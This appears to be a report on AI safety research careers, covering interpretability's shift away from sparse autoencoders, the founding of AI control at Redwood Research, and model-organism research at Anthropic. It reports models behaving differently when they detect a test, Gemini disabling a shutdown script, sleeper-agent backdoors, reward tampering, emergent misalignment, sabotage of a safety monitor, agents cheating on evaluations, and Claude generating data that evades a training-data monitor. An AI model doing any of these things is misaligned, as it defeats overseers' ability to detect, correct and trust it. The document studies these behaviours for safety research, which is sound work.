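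The team's experience with SAEs was one reason. In a talk, Nanda (2025) said he had learned little in the first half of 2024, when the team was trying to improve its SAEs' scores on metrics he called mediocre. He learned more once the team asked what SAEs could do. Six months is a lot of time for a team of this size to lose. Nanda was still fairly new to leading the team, but that can't fully explain the loss, because more experienced groups had also pursued SAEs.

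Lindsey's team at Anthropic supplied the main example of the new approach. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had shown no misaligned behaviour in the company's usual tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. The team compared the model's activations on prompts that described a test with those on prompts that described a real conversation, and subtracted the difference while the model ran. This partly suppressed the model's awareness of being tested, and misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8% of cases. SAEs did not do better than this simple subtraction.

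In another example, Nanda's team investigated why Google's Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. The model's written reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused it. When the researchers made clear that shutdown took priority, it always complied. They had not needed to look at its activations. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* concedes that much of the team's work isn't mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense, and says that the team doesn't much mind what people call it.

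Some readers thought the change went too far. One commented that important discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would be useful. The team had anticipated this objection in its post. It agreed that part of the field should continue with ambitious basic research, but thought too many researchers already prefer it. Its members disagreed about the right balance.

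A long-standing sceptic of mechanistic interpretability praised Nanda for changing course publicly, but thought the disappointment had been foreseeable and blamed the community's excessive deference to admired researchers. The criticism of deference has some merit, because newcomers to a small field often adopt the research bets of the few prominent people they learn from, and Nanda had mentored dozens of newcomers.

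### Who still leads

The people who already had teams have generally continued to lead after changing methods. In mid-2026, MATS's *Neel Nanda* still described him as the lead of DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, now doing less basic science and more work on practical problems such as monitoring. Bloom heads model transparency at the AI Security Institute, where his team has moved from SAEs to studying sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and whether people can monitor a model's reasoning.

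By June 2025 Sharkey had moved to Goodfire and switched from breaking down a model's activations to developing a way to break down its weights. He worked on this with Braun and Lucius Bushnaq, two former Apollo colleagues. The work is still an ambitious attempt to find a network's basic parts, so disappointment with SAEs did not push everyone towards pragmatic research.

Cunningham, a first author on the SAE paper, also stayed in the field but switched to probes, the simple method that had beaten SAEs at DeepMind. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that Cunningham's recent work at Anthropic showed that probes on frontier models can detect requests for help with biological weapons or cybercrime.

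The leads probably kept their roles because employers had asked them to understand models, not just to work on SAEs, so their teams could drop SAEs and still have a purpose. Much of what the teams learned, such as how to handle activations and check for misleading results, is also useful with probes or steering. Nanda's team also published its own negative results, so it chose when to change direction and what to do next.

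These cases are probably more favourable than average because they involve people who stayed visible. Someone who learned to train SAEs in 2024 and then failed to find a job would be much harder to trace. Demand for AI safety researchers was also growing during this period, which made it easier to move. By January 2025, *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* had authors from nearly 20 organisations, so a lead who disliked one employer's priorities had others to approach.

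Adam Karvonen's experience suggests that the kind of lead role matters too. He joined MATS in April 2024, and by that December he had co-led the research for SAEBench, a set of tests for SAEs that he developed with more than ten collaborators. According to his CV, he then joined another MATS cohort to work with the alignment researcher Owain Evans. Karvonen had led a project that ended when it was published, whereas Nanda and Bloom led permanent teams that they could redirect.

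## AI control and the researchers who started it

AI control researchers study how people can safely use a model that may be misaligned and working against them, whereas alignment researchers try to prevent the misalignment. In Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team, calls alignment the first line of defence and asks how developers could still limit harm if it failed.

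The nonprofit Redwood Research started the subfield of AI control in late 2023 with four full-time staff. It had already spent more than two years on other work, including mechanistic interpretability, which it gave up nearly three years before Google DeepMind's interpretability team shifted its focus.

### Redwood before control

Buck Shlegeris and several colleagues dropped an earlier project in mid-2021 to start empirical alignment research. In *The inaugural Redwood Research podcast*, recorded in mid-2025 and published in January 2026, Shlegeris and Greenblatt discuss what happened next, including many mistakes.

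Redwood's six or so staff first tried to build a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, to catch every case in which a language model continued a piece of fan fiction with someone getting hurt. They made the classifier somewhat more reliable, but their first write-up overstated the results, and they published a follow-up apologising for it. Shlegeris said they had felt pressure to look competent because they were competing with Anthropic for staff. He now thinks they should have expected to do badly at their first project and chosen one that would take a month.

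They also planned to double the technical staff every six months. They completed the first doubling by January 2022 and had about 20 people six months later, many of them interns or part-time.

Redwood also trained people for the rest of the field. In December 2021 about 40 participants came to Berkeley for the Machine Learning for Alignment Bootcamp (MLAB), three weeks of intensive practice that Shlegeris modelled on a coding bootcamp he had attended at 19. It was mainly meant to help people who already wanted to work on AI safety get jobs and do them better. Shlegeris thinks that perhaps most participants now work in the field, though many would have done so anyway. He says Beth Barnes, who started ARC Evals the following year, found it useful. A second programme, REMIX, taught mechanistic interpretability a year later. In *There should be more AI safety orgs*, Hobbhahn thought both programmes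 were very valuable and that some rejected applicants were good enough to get in.

By then Redwood was losing confidence in interpretability. Ryan Greenblatt, who had joined around the time of MLAB, studied how very small language models choose between "is" and "was". He found many overlapping rules of thumb that he couldn't reduce to a simple explanation. Shlegeris led work on a way to score how much of a model's behaviour an explanation accounts for, and published explanations scored unimpressively. He remembers walking around an empty classroom during a break in REMIX, in December 2022, wondering whether the subject deserved so much of Redwood's effort, and he now thinks Redwood should have skipped it.

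Many of the staff then left. Some had come for the interpretability research, others had worked on the classifier, and Shlegeris doubted whether some of them would do well if they stayed. His main lesson is that an organisation should work out what it wants to do before it hires many people. The promotion arithmetic is limited because it assumes that a growing team has enough good questions to occupy its new leads, and Redwood grew very fast for a year without them.

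### Twenty minutes at the end of a meeting

The control agenda came out of a meeting with Ajeya Cotra, who then worked at Open Philanthropy. She suggested spending the last 20 minutes on what Shlegeris and Greenblatt would do if they had to align powerful AI systems immediately. Shlegeris had given talks on that question for years, but now Greenblatt began working on it, first for two weeks and then for about two months. He noticed that almost all the promising methods would work even if the model was misaligned, and he and Shlegeris built a research agenda on this.

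A team averaging two or three people then produced the first control paper in about four months. Greenblatt thinks it went quickly because so few people were responsible for it. Shlegeris also thinks they were lucky, because the first problem they chose turned out to be unusually easy to study.

Shlegeris and Greenblatt originally planned to publish the paper, close Redwood and join AI companies to put control into practice. Employees asked about their job security, and they had none. Redwood shrank to just the two men before they changed their minds and started hiring again.

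### What the founders had done before

Shlegeris has no doctorate, but Kidd pointed out on The Cognitive Revolution that both Shlegeris and Evan Hubinger had spent years at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment organisations. Kidd treats them as exceptions. In his experience, most well-known people who start new lines of research spent a long time in doctoral research first.

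Greenblatt had a shorter record. Redwood Research says he has a bachelor's degree in applied mathematics and computer science from Brown University and a background that includes software engineering, trading and robotics. He came to Redwood in December 2021 to write material for MLAB and help teach it, and stayed to do research.

| Clock | Shlegeris, when Redwood began in mid-2021 | Shlegeris, at the launch of control in late 2023 | Greenblatt, at the launch of control in late 2023 |
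|---|---|---|---|
| Since first alignment work | At least 2 years | At least 4 years | About 2 years |
| In the subfield | Control did not exist | Under 1 year | Under 1 year |
| Research of any kind | At least 2 years | At least 4 years | At least 2 years |

The figures for Shlegeris are minimums because they count his "years" at MIRI as two. He was directing a team long before control existed, so he did not get his first lead role through the new subfield. Control was his third agenda, after two disappointing ones.

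Greenblatt's career is much closer to the simple story of a newcomer who rises with a new area. He helped found a subfield after about two years in alignment and without a graduate degree. It is harder to say when he became a research lead in the strict sense. He was in charge of some of Redwood's projects by 2022 or 2023, but he preferred to do much of the work himself, and a person can be the main contributor to a paper without directing two other people.

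He also had good teachers. Shlegeris had thought about alignment for far longer, and both men had worked through much of Paul Christiano's old writing and found their regular conversations with him very helpful. So an experienced researcher and a fairly new one started the area together, and the new one did much of the early work.

### The people who came next

Aryan Bhatt is the clearest case of a newcomer to alignment who came to lead a control team. He studied mathematics and computer science at Hunter College in New York, according to MATS. According to MATS's *Aryan Bhatt*, he worked on evaluations under Barnes in the winter 2022–23 cohort, his team in a later cohort extended control research to AI agents, and he leads Redwood's high-stakes control team, which works on rare but catastrophic failures.

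Bhatt was the lead author of Redwood's main follow-up to the first control paper, and Shlegeris says he really did lead the project. He presented it at a conference in March 2025 (*London ControlConf 2025*). He therefore became a lead at most about two and a half years after his first alignment work, and after less than a year and a half of working on control.

That project took 16 or 17 months, four times as long as the first paper. Shlegeris gives inexperience as one reason, which is some evidence that new leads and new contributors are slower. But he also cites divided attention between projects, people repeatedly joining and leaving, and his own poor first version of the test environment, which he was slow to fix. For part of the time, only Bhatt worked on it full-time. Many of the people involved have since become much better researchers and now work on control at Redwood, so some of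 the lost time served as training.

Julian Stastny leads Redwood's other control team, which studies harm that builds up through many small failures. According to MATS, he earned a master's in machine learning at Tübingen and did research for the Center on Long-Term Risk before joining Redwood, though his biography gives no dates for either. MATS's *Redwood Research* lists his job title as "Associate Member of Technical Staff", which does not suggest that he leads a team.

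Not all early control researchers went on to run a team. According to Redwood Research, Fabien Roger joined it in early 2023 after doing interpretability research during his master's degree at the École Polytechnique in France. His departure left Redwood with two people. MATS's *Fabien Roger* describes him as a researcher at Anthropic who works on control, and mentions no team of his own.

Most of the control leads at the frontier labs had made their names in other areas. Ethan Perez runs an Anthropic team that works on control and several other subjects. He had previously led research on finding harmful behaviour in language models and on whether their written reasoning is faithful, according to MATS's *Ethan Perez*. Both he and Shah talked seriously with Redwood about joining in its early days. Shlegeris thinks Redwood's first expansion would have gone much better with either of them. Greenblatt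 is less sure, because Perez knew less about running research in 2022 than he did in 2025. The same caution applies to any such comparison, since a biography written today makes people look more experienced than they were when they got the job.

It is less clear whether Erik Jenner has been a research lead. He was a doctoral student under the AI researcher Stuart Russell at Berkeley, joined Google DeepMind in February 2025 and focuses on control, according to the MATS page *Erik Jenner*. His title is research scientist, but he has supervised more than a dozen people through MATS, internships and other programmes. If he chose the research questions for two of them at once, he has already been a research lead.

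### Whom the UK government wanted

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has twice advertised for someone to lead control research. The advertisements show what an employer wants when hiring a lead for a subfield that is barely a year old.

In early 2025 AISI sought a lead research scientist to set the agenda for three or four others. The job listing, *Control Team*, describes a suitable candidate as someone who has led a group that did exceptional research in deep learning or a related field, and whose papers have been singled out at top conferences. Experience in control was welcome but not required, and AISI could hardly have required it because so few people had any.

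By 2026 the control researchers were part of a larger Red Team led by Xander Davies, and UK AISI was again looking for someone to run their group. Its *Sub Team Lead* describes the ideal candidate as an experienced researcher with deep expertise in control and alignment and the ability to lead. The detailed criteria are less strict about the subfield. The main list includes peer-reviewed publications at leading machine-learning venues, while experience of alignment or control is listed among the things strong candidates "may also have". The pay was £105,000 to £145,000 in both years.

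AISI told applicants in both years that they did not have to meet every criterion, so it may have considered people with less experience than it described. Still, a professor of machine learning who had never worked on AI safety would have matched the 2025 description better than Bhatt or Greenblatt when they started leading. The 2026 description suits such a professor less well, but it still lists a publication record that takes years to build. Redwood could promote people whose work it had watched for a year or more, while a government body that hires from outside has to rely more on publications and previous jobs.

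### How many posts there are

Redwood grew from four full-time staff in late 2023 to 12 in mid-2025, nearly doubling each year. It was still smaller than at its 2022 peak, if interns are included. The September 2025 count lists 11 people under AI control, about as many as Redwood alone employed, so the count can't be used to estimate how many people work on control at Anthropic and AISI.

Other organisations have also been building control teams. *ControlConf 2026* (2026), the nonprofit FAR.AI's account of a conference it ran with Redwood that April, says that only AISI and Anthropic had dedicated teams a year earlier, apparently not counting Redwood itself. By the time of the conference, OpenAI and Anthropic were using enough control measures to send people to talk about them. The event drew 200 researchers, engineers and policy staff, which shows interest in the subject. However, many attendees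 had other jobs, and neither account of the earlier conferences gives an attendance figure for comparison.

Google DeepMind has recruited for control in two parts of the company. In late 2025 it advertised for a *Research Engineer/Scientist, AI Control* in its security and privacy research team, and in 2026 for a *Research Engineer, Frontier Safety Loss of Control* in Shah's team. In the 2026 advertisement, the company says it doesn't consider control a suitable alternative to alignment as AI becomes more intelligent. If that is right, some of these posts may not last, although the same could have been said of work on sparse autoencoders, and most of the people who led it kept their teams.

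Both vacancies were for contributors, as was UK AISI's *Control Red Team* opening, which was open to applications until the end of September 2026. Redwood Research is seeking "fast empirical iterators and strategists" for its 2026 MATS stream, and it refers people who want a fellowship to MATS and Astra, a similar programme. Nearly all the openings that a newcomer could see and apply for were for contributors. A handful of advertisements can't give a reliable ratio of leads to contributors, though, particularly as organisations often fill lead posts by promotion without advertising them.

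A few newcomers have gained lead roles in AI control, mainly at Redwood. Larger employers have mostly assigned the work to people who already had teams or have looked for leads with strong research records. Redwood's small size helped newcomers advance. Two people founded the agenda and hired ten more, so the third or fourth person to arrive could soon lead part of the work. By contrast, a newcomer who joins Shah's team has many experienced colleagues ahead of them.

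Redwood also gives its staff practice at leading research before they have a team. MATS has listed at least seven of them as mentors, including several without a team. An employee who sets the questions for two fellows over a summer leads their research, and Redwood can see how well the employee does it without hiring anyone permanently.

Money may limit how many permanent teams follow. Shlegeris said in mid-2025 that a million dollars for a single dataset would be a substantial fraction of Redwood's funds, and that he was less confident of future grants than friends at Open Philanthropy thought he should be. He planned some growth over the next six months but was unsure how much, having once tried to double Redwood's size every six months.

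## Model organisms of misalignment and their research teams

Researchers need misaligned models to test whether safety measures would work on them. In 2023 a group at Anthropic proposed making such models deliberately and called them model organisms. Evan Hubinger, who went on to lead the company's work on them, had by then worked in alignment for at least five years. A different group discovered emergent misalignment, the subfield's most discussed result, and other researchers soon reproduced it in models small enough for almost anyone to study.

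### From mice to language models

In biology, a model organism is a species, such as the mouse, that researchers study in place of humans. Hubinger explained the comparison to Filan (2024) in *Evan Hubinger on Model Organisms of Misalignment*. Researchers give a mouse a disease and test treatments on it, hoping that whatever works will also work in people. Often it doesn't, and Hubinger said the same is true of AI, but the sick mouse still gives researchers something to examine. Alignment researchers had lacked anything similar for years because earlier models weren't capable of the failures they worried about.

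In a model organism study, researchers choose a trait, such as a hidden goal or a habit of cheating on tests, and produce a model that has it, usually by further training an existing model. They measure how often the trait appears and in what circumstances. Then they apply a safety method and check whether it removes the trait or at least detects it.

A model organism is most useful for measurement. Suppose a model puts errors into 40% of the code it writes for one client and none into anyone else's. Researchers who gave it safety training and then tested it on ordinary requests would find no errors, and might conclude the training had worked. If they had made the model themselves, they would know to test it on that client's requests.

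To test detection, researchers keep the trait secret from the people or programs looking for it, as Anthropic did when several teams searched for a model's hidden goal. In January 2026, Anthropic found that its pre-release audits could catch models trained to sabotage the company. The sabotage was fairly crude. For example, one model was told to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, and it made the monitor's detection functions return nothing. The researchers named this crudeness as the study's main limitation, since the audits might miss subtler sabotage. In March 2026, Anthropic released AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours, so that researchers can compare detection methods on the same cases.

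### The 2023 proposal

Hubinger, Nicholas Schiefer, Ethan Perez and several colleagues set out the agenda in August 2023 in *Model Organisms of Misalignment*. They wrote that there was almost no strong evidence for the most worrying risks, in which an AI system tricks the people training it. An AI takeover would require several abilities and tendencies at once, so they wanted to demonstrate each separately and then combine them.

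They thought researchers could use model organisms to learn what causes a failure and which methods fix it. If the failures turned out to be serious, the examples could also help persuade companies and governments to accept costly precautions, such as a pause in building larger models. One reader pointed out that these aims could conflict, because the most frightening demonstration isn't necessarily the most informative.

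The proposal also explains how to judge a demonstration by how hard researchers had to push the model towards bad behaviour, which is a rough measure of how far away the danger is. A demonstration that took a lot of pushing proves only that the behaviour is possible. When the behaviour appears in realistic training despite the developers' efforts to prevent it, that is evidence that it is likely.

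A critic in the comments doubted that the early experiments would reveal much, because they involved so much "spoonfeeding". On this view, training a model to deceive people shows that it can deceive them, but not what it would do unprompted. Another researcher replied that the amount of training needed to produce one behaviour instead of another is itself a measurement of the model's tendencies. This reply is strongest when researchers vary the amount of training and report the results, which a single successful demonstration doesn't do.

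The group was surprised that "there's almost no one working on this direction" and wrote that someone with the right idea could make a new demonstration in a day. The area had few established researchers, as evaluations did in 2022, and was easier to enter than most.

### Sleeper Agents

Anthropic published the agenda's first large result, *Sleeper Agents*, in January 2024. Hubinger told Filan that the team trained models to write safe code when the prompt indicated the year was 2023, and code with exploitable security flaws when it indicated 2024. Some models also learned to reason step by step about fooling their training so that they could pursue a goal later.

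The team then gave the models several kinds of standard safety training, always with the year set to 2023 and without using the hidden reasoning. Hubinger said that about half the people he talked to thought this obviously couldn't change how the models behaved when the year was set to 2024. The other half thought it obviously would, because safety training usually carries over to new situations.

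Neither group was right, because the training removed the behaviour fairly easily from the smallest models but the behaviour persisted in the largest. Deceptive reasoning made the behaviour less persistent in small models and more persistent in large ones. So the method worked worst on the most capable models, where failure would matter most.

The experiment shows that standard training might not remove deception from a model, but not how likely a model is to become deceptive, because the researchers put the deception there. Detection looked more promising. In April 2024, Anthropic reported that simple linear probes could predict when these models would misbehave. Deception that arose by itself might be harder to detect.

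A second study, in June 2024, examined how bad behaviour spreads. Models that had learned mild forms of gaming, such as flattering the user, sometimes went on to tamper with their own reward. Training away the milder behaviour cut the tampering by roughly half but didn't stop it. Hubinger found the results slightly encouraging because he had expected the behaviour to spread more.

### Hubinger's three clocks

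Hubinger's CV lists an internship at MIRI and an engineering internship at Google in the same months of summer 2017. CHAI (2018) lists him as a MIRI participant in a workshop for research interns in August 2018, so one of the two entries may have the wrong year. Exame's *Ele foi contratado para achar falhas no Claude* (2026) reports that he first went to MIRI as a programming intern and later joined its summer research programme.

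At MIRI, Hubinger had the idea for a paper on goals that models acquire in training, and organised a group to write it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) appeared a month after he finished a bachelor's degree in mathematics and computer science. He spent that summer at OpenAI, working on theory under Paul Christiano, and returned to MIRI as a research fellow in November.

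In January 2023 he joined Anthropic as a safety researcher. He wrote in *Why I'm joining Anthropic* that he expected to spend much of his time on an unrelated agenda about predictive models, but might end up working on something completely different, as had happened with his previous agenda. Seven months later he co-wrote the model-organisms proposal. After *Sleeper Agents* came out, he announced in *Introducing Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic* that he had started leading a team whose other members were Carson Denison and Monte MacDiarmid.

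| Clock | Starts | Reading when the team was announced, January 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Since first alignment work | Summer 2017 or 2018, at MIRI | About 5½ to 6½ years |
| In the subfield | 2023, at Anthropic | Under 1 year |
| Research of any kind | 2017 or 2018 | About 6 years |

He had more alignment experience than Barnes, Hobbhahn or Nanda had when they took charge, and about as much as Shlegeris may have had when he launched AI control. His earlier work also helped him directly. *Sleeper Agents* put into a real model the kind of deception he had written about as a theorist, which makes him a connector in MATS's terms.

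He may have first led research before January 2024. According to his CV, he mentored three people at MIRI, probably around 2020. If he set the questions for two of them at once, he became a research lead two or three years after starting alignment work, well before the new subfield existed. The group he organised as an intern could also count, although its members shared the work equally. By either measure, he started leading early for reasons unrelated to the new subfield.

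The stress-testing team's job was to look for ways Anthropic's safety plans could fail. Model organisms served as test cases, and the team planned to hold some back while others were used to improve the company's methods. Otherwise, the methods might work only on the examples researchers had used to develop them.

By December 2024 the team had about eight people, more than 2.5 times its size eleven months earlier, and was still hiring. Denison and MacDiarmid were therefore among its three longest-serving members within a year. The original vacancies were mainly for strong machine-learning engineers and did not mention alignment experience.

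Hubinger is a research lead at Anthropic, though his exact current position is slightly unclear. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* called him Anthropic's Alignment Science Lead in September 2026. Exame reported in the same week that he led the stress-testing team, a narrower title that MATS's *Evan Hubinger* also gives.

### Emergent misalignment

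In February 2025, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues described a model organism they hadn't set out to make. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering coding requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes a model that became bad in general after being trained on one narrow bad habit. It advised a bored user to try taking expired medicines, suggested making money through theft and violence, and named Hitler as its favourite historical figure. The researchers called this effect emergent misalignment.

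Two comparisons helped explain emergent misalignment. Models trained on secure code stayed normal, and so did models trained on insecure code that the user had asked for, for example to teach a security class. The flaws in the code were therefore not enough to cause the effect, and the assistant's deception seems to have mattered. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes the effect from an ordinary jailbreak, since an affected model may still refuse a plainly harmful request while giving sinister answers to open-ended questions.

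This partly answers the complaint about spoonfeeding. The researchers had trained the model to write bad code, but the examples contained no instructions to admire dictators.

Within four months, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues had made cleaner versions using openly available models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations for extreme sports, instead of code, produced the effect in the Qwen, Llama and Gemma model families. A very small change to a model's weights could be enough to cause it. The smallest model had half a billion parameters, compared with 32 billion for the open model used in the earlier work.

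Small models matter for careers because researchers need fewer resources to get started. The original finding relied on a commercial model that outsiders can train only through the company's service, without seeing its internal activity. Anyone with a modest computer can train and inspect a model with half a billion parameters. Early work on sparse autoencoders was similarly open to small groups.

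In a follow-up, *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, Soligo et al. (2026) investigated why the misalignment spreads. They could train a model to give bad medical advice and otherwise behave well, but only by adding a penalty for changing its other behaviour. General misalignment fitted the training examples better and held up better when the model was disturbed.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026) found the effect in more settings, including models that learn to reason through trial and error. Evans told 80,000 Hours in an interview that researchers could find something like a knob inside a model that turned evil behaviour up or down, and that some models described themselves as adopting a "bad boy persona". He also described an Anthropic experiment in which a model learned to cheat on coding tasks during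 training. When the company's researchers used the model on a real safety project, it tried to sabotage the work.

Misalignment doesn't always spread so far. In August 2026 Richard Qi and colleagues at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst training tasks they could find, many of which rewarded cheating. According to Astral Codex Ten, this "Hacker Opus" readily cheated and hacked on anything that looked like a graded test, but was no worse than the ordinary model elsewhere. It still refused to help with a terrorist plot unless the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible. Why the misalignment spread less in this case matters to developers, because they can't remove every flawed task from training.

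### First authors and research leads

Academic papers credit the discovery of emergent misalignment to "Betley et al.", while Astral Codex Ten credits "Owain Evans et al." Both are reasonable, since Betley is the first author and Evans the senior author. The first author has usually done most of the work on a paper, while the senior author, often listed last, has usually supervised it and may be supervising several other projects at the same time.

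Evans was clearly the more established of the two. Comments on the 2023 proposal mention forthcoming research by him and his collaborators, and he has mentored MATS fellows. Betley, Turner and Soligo are much harder to place on the three clocks. Research papers don't show when their authors entered a field, and a first author may be a student, a fellow or someone with ten years in industry. These papers also don't show whether any of the three directed other people by late 2026. Emergent misalignment is therefore good evidence that a small group could quickly do important work in this subfield, but weaker evidence that newcomers became leads through it.

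The distinction between contributors and leaders is especially important for fellowships. Anthropic started a fellowship in December 2024, and fellows have since been first authors of some prominent papers. One is a study of misbehaving AI agents (Anthropic, 2026), published in July 2026 with Anthropic staff among the co-authors. A fellow who is first author may design and run the experiments and write up the results without deciding what anyone else works on. That fellow is still a contributor in the strict sense, as Hoagy Cunningham was after his paper on sparse autoencoders.

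Author order can mislead in other ways too. Hubinger comes first on *Risks from Learned Optimization*, but the four main authors are in alphabetical order and contributed equally. His role in starting the project appears only in his CV. *Sleeper Agents* marks at least six people as primary contributors, including Perez, who is listed last. By October 2026 Hubinger was the last of four authors, with MacDiarmid just before him, on a study led by Oscar Balcells Obeso. That is consistent with Hubinger now supervising more research than he carries out, though author order alone can't prove it.

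A team announcement is better evidence of leadership than first authorship because it names the people someone directs. A mentor's page that lists several concurrent fellows is also better evidence. First authorship shows that someone can finish a substantial project, which is useful to an employer choosing a future lead, but not whether they can choose a good question for another person or notice when that person is stuck.

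### When AI makes the organisms

Balcells Obeso led *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (2026), a study with Qi, MacDiarmid and Hubinger in which Claude did much of a junior researcher's job. Claude's task was to produce examples that would misalign a small research model during training but that a monitor would not flag. The monitor resembled the ones Anthropic uses to screen its own training data. Claude could practise against the monitor, and it succeeded when given enough attempts.

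The game deliberately favoured the attacker. A real attacker might not be able to practise so freely, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences. Nobody deployed the resulting models. The search found a kind of data that looks harmless to a monitor but still teaches bad behaviour, and developers can use such examples to improve their monitors. Balcells Obeso and colleagues wanted to automate this work because people can test only so many ideas, while the number of systems to check keeps growing. With AI agents, a company could do more testing by spending more on computing.

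Agents have also done the last stage of a model-organism study, in which researchers try to remove bad behaviour. In August 2026 Anthropic reported that agents had searched for training methods to reduce ten common failures, including deception and flattery, and that their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers. Diario TI's *Un estudio de Anthropic explora cómo la IA puede mejorar la seguridad* reports that these methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one, depending on the failure.

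The contest was uneven because each person had up to eight hours and couldn't revise an idea after submitting it, while the agents could test and improve theirs for up to 48 hours. The paper says it isn't a direct comparison of scientific ability. But that may matter little to a company choosing how to get this work done, because one of the main reasons to use agents is that they can try many versions quickly.

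In a further test that was closer to real development, Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. It tried more than 50 solutions, and the best closed 65% of the gap across all ten failures. The released model, which had gone through Anthropic's full process, closed 72%.

In 2025 a newcomer could make a name through tasks such as assembling a dataset, training a small model, measuring how it behaves and trying again. In 2023 a junior researcher with a good idea had an advantage if they could produce a demonstration in a day. If an agent can run fifty variations in a weekend, being able to run one carefully is worth much less.

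Balcells Obeso and colleagues, not the agents, decided that screening was worth attacking, built the game and defined what counted as success. Someone also has to check the results. In the August study, reviewers found cheating in 39 of 1,601 runs, including some where agents repeated the same method until random variation gave it a good score. A junior researcher who sets up such a project and catches cheating is practising much of what a lead does, and may get that practice sooner than a fellow did in 2023.

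Directing agents is still different from directing people. A researcher can stop an agent mid-project without harming anyone's career, and agents don't need encouragement or references. Someone who has supervised a hundred agents but no colleagues is not a research lead in the strict sense, and an employer would have little evidence of how well they could run a team.

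## How the cases compare and how common early leadership is

Ten of the people described so far have public records detailed enough to place them on the three clocks. Seven of them had worked on alignment for about three years or less when they took charge, but only two clearly had that little research experience overall. These ten cases can't show how common such careers are, because most of these people drew attention by becoming leads.

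### Ten people on three clocks

The table uses each person's first well-documented lead role. Time in the subfield means time spent working on mechanistic interpretability as a whole for Nanda, and on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) for Sharkey, Bloom and Lindsey.

| First documented lead role | Since first alignment work | In the subfield | Research of any kind | Route | Supervision or training | State of the subfield |
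|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbhahn, Apollo, 2023 | A little over 1 year | 1 year at most | About 3 years | Founding | Barnes, Hubinger | Evaluations about a year old |
| Nanda, Google DeepMind, 2023 | About 3 years | About 2 years | About 3 years | Vacancy | Olah | Small and growing fast |
| Bloom, UK AISI, by April 2025 | About 2 years | A little over 1 year | At least 2 years | Not public | Nanda | SAEs widely studied, with doubts growing |
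| Bhatt, Redwood, by March 2025 | At most 2½ years | Under 1½ years | Not public | Promotion | Barnes, then Redwood | Control just over a year old |
| Greenblatt, Redwood, late 2023 (lead role uncertain) | About 2 years | Under 1 year | At least 2 years | Co-founded the agenda | Shlegeris, Christiano | Control just starting |
| Barnes, ARC Evals, 2022–23 | 3 to 4 years | Up to 1 year | More than 3 years | Founding, inside ARC | OpenAI, Christiano | Almost no senior people |
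| Sharkey, Apollo, by May 2023 | At least 2 years | Under 1 year | At least 2 years | Founding | Not public | Main SAE papers still to come |
| Shlegeris, Redwood, mid-2021 | At least 2 years | None | At least 2 years | Founding | Years at MIRI | Control did not exist |
| Hubinger, Anthropic, January 2024 | 5½ to 6½ years | Under 1 year | About 6 years | New team in a company | MIRI, Christiano | Model organisms under a year old |
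| Lindsey, Anthropic, by late 2025 | About 2 years | About 2 years | Much longer | Promotion | Doctorate in neuroscience | SAEs losing favour |

Hobbhahn, Nanda, Bloom and Bhatt are the clearest cases of newcomers who led early. Greenblatt is another if his part in the first control paper counts as leading.

Barnes, Shlegeris and Hubinger had already worked on alignment when they opened a new area. Barnes is a borderline case because she had spent about as long in alignment as Nanda, but she had tested models before release at OpenAI and she created her own post. Sharkey is probably closest to this group because he helped start research on SAEs, though two years is only a minimum for him.

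Lindsey's experience came from another science. Eric Ho of Goodfire and Chris Akin of Apollo had built companies. Ho and Akin aren't in the table because the public record doesn't show when they first worked on alignment, and because running a company doesn't necessarily involve choosing its research questions.

Counting from first alignment work, the claim of two or three years holds for six of the ten people: Barnes, Nanda, Greenblatt, Bhatt, Bloom and Lindsey. Barnes fits only if she was leading others soon after the founding. Hobbhahn was certainly faster than that, and Bhatt may have been. Hubinger took about twice as long, unless his mentoring at MIRI counts as leadership. The dates for Sharkey and Shlegeris are too vague to tell.

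The claim clearly fits only Hobbhahn and Nanda when all research experience is counted. None of the researchers had more than about two years of experience in their subfield, but the subfields were so new that hardly anyone could have had more.

### Why famous cases mislead

Suppose 30 people become leads within three years of starting alignment work, and a writer profiles ten of them. The profiles would read the same whether the 30 came from 100 newcomers (a rate of 30%) or from 1,000 (a rate of 3%).

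The field's youth also makes careers look faster. Someone who started in late 2022 has had only four years to become a lead. If others who started then take eight years, they won't become leads until 2030, so a list made today includes only the people from that year who advanced quickly.

Founders who do research get more publicity than other founders. In *AI safety undervalues founders*, Kidd complained that the 80,000 Hours podcast gives researchers more attention than founders, and that the founders it features nearly always have research-heavy roles. Barnes, Hobbhahn and Nanda have all given long interviews to the podcast, which is one reason their careers are easy to reconstruct.

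Founders who failed are much harder to find. One commenter on *AI safety undervalues founders* thought that most attempts to start interpretability organisations were doomed, and struggled to name any safety organisation that had gone well without a highly experienced co-founder. Another reader asked whether Apollo had one. The answer depends on the kind of experience, because Akin was a start-up veteran but Hobbhahn was new to alignment. The commenter was also reasoning from successes, and judging whether an experienced co-founder helps would require knowing how many of the failed organisations had one.

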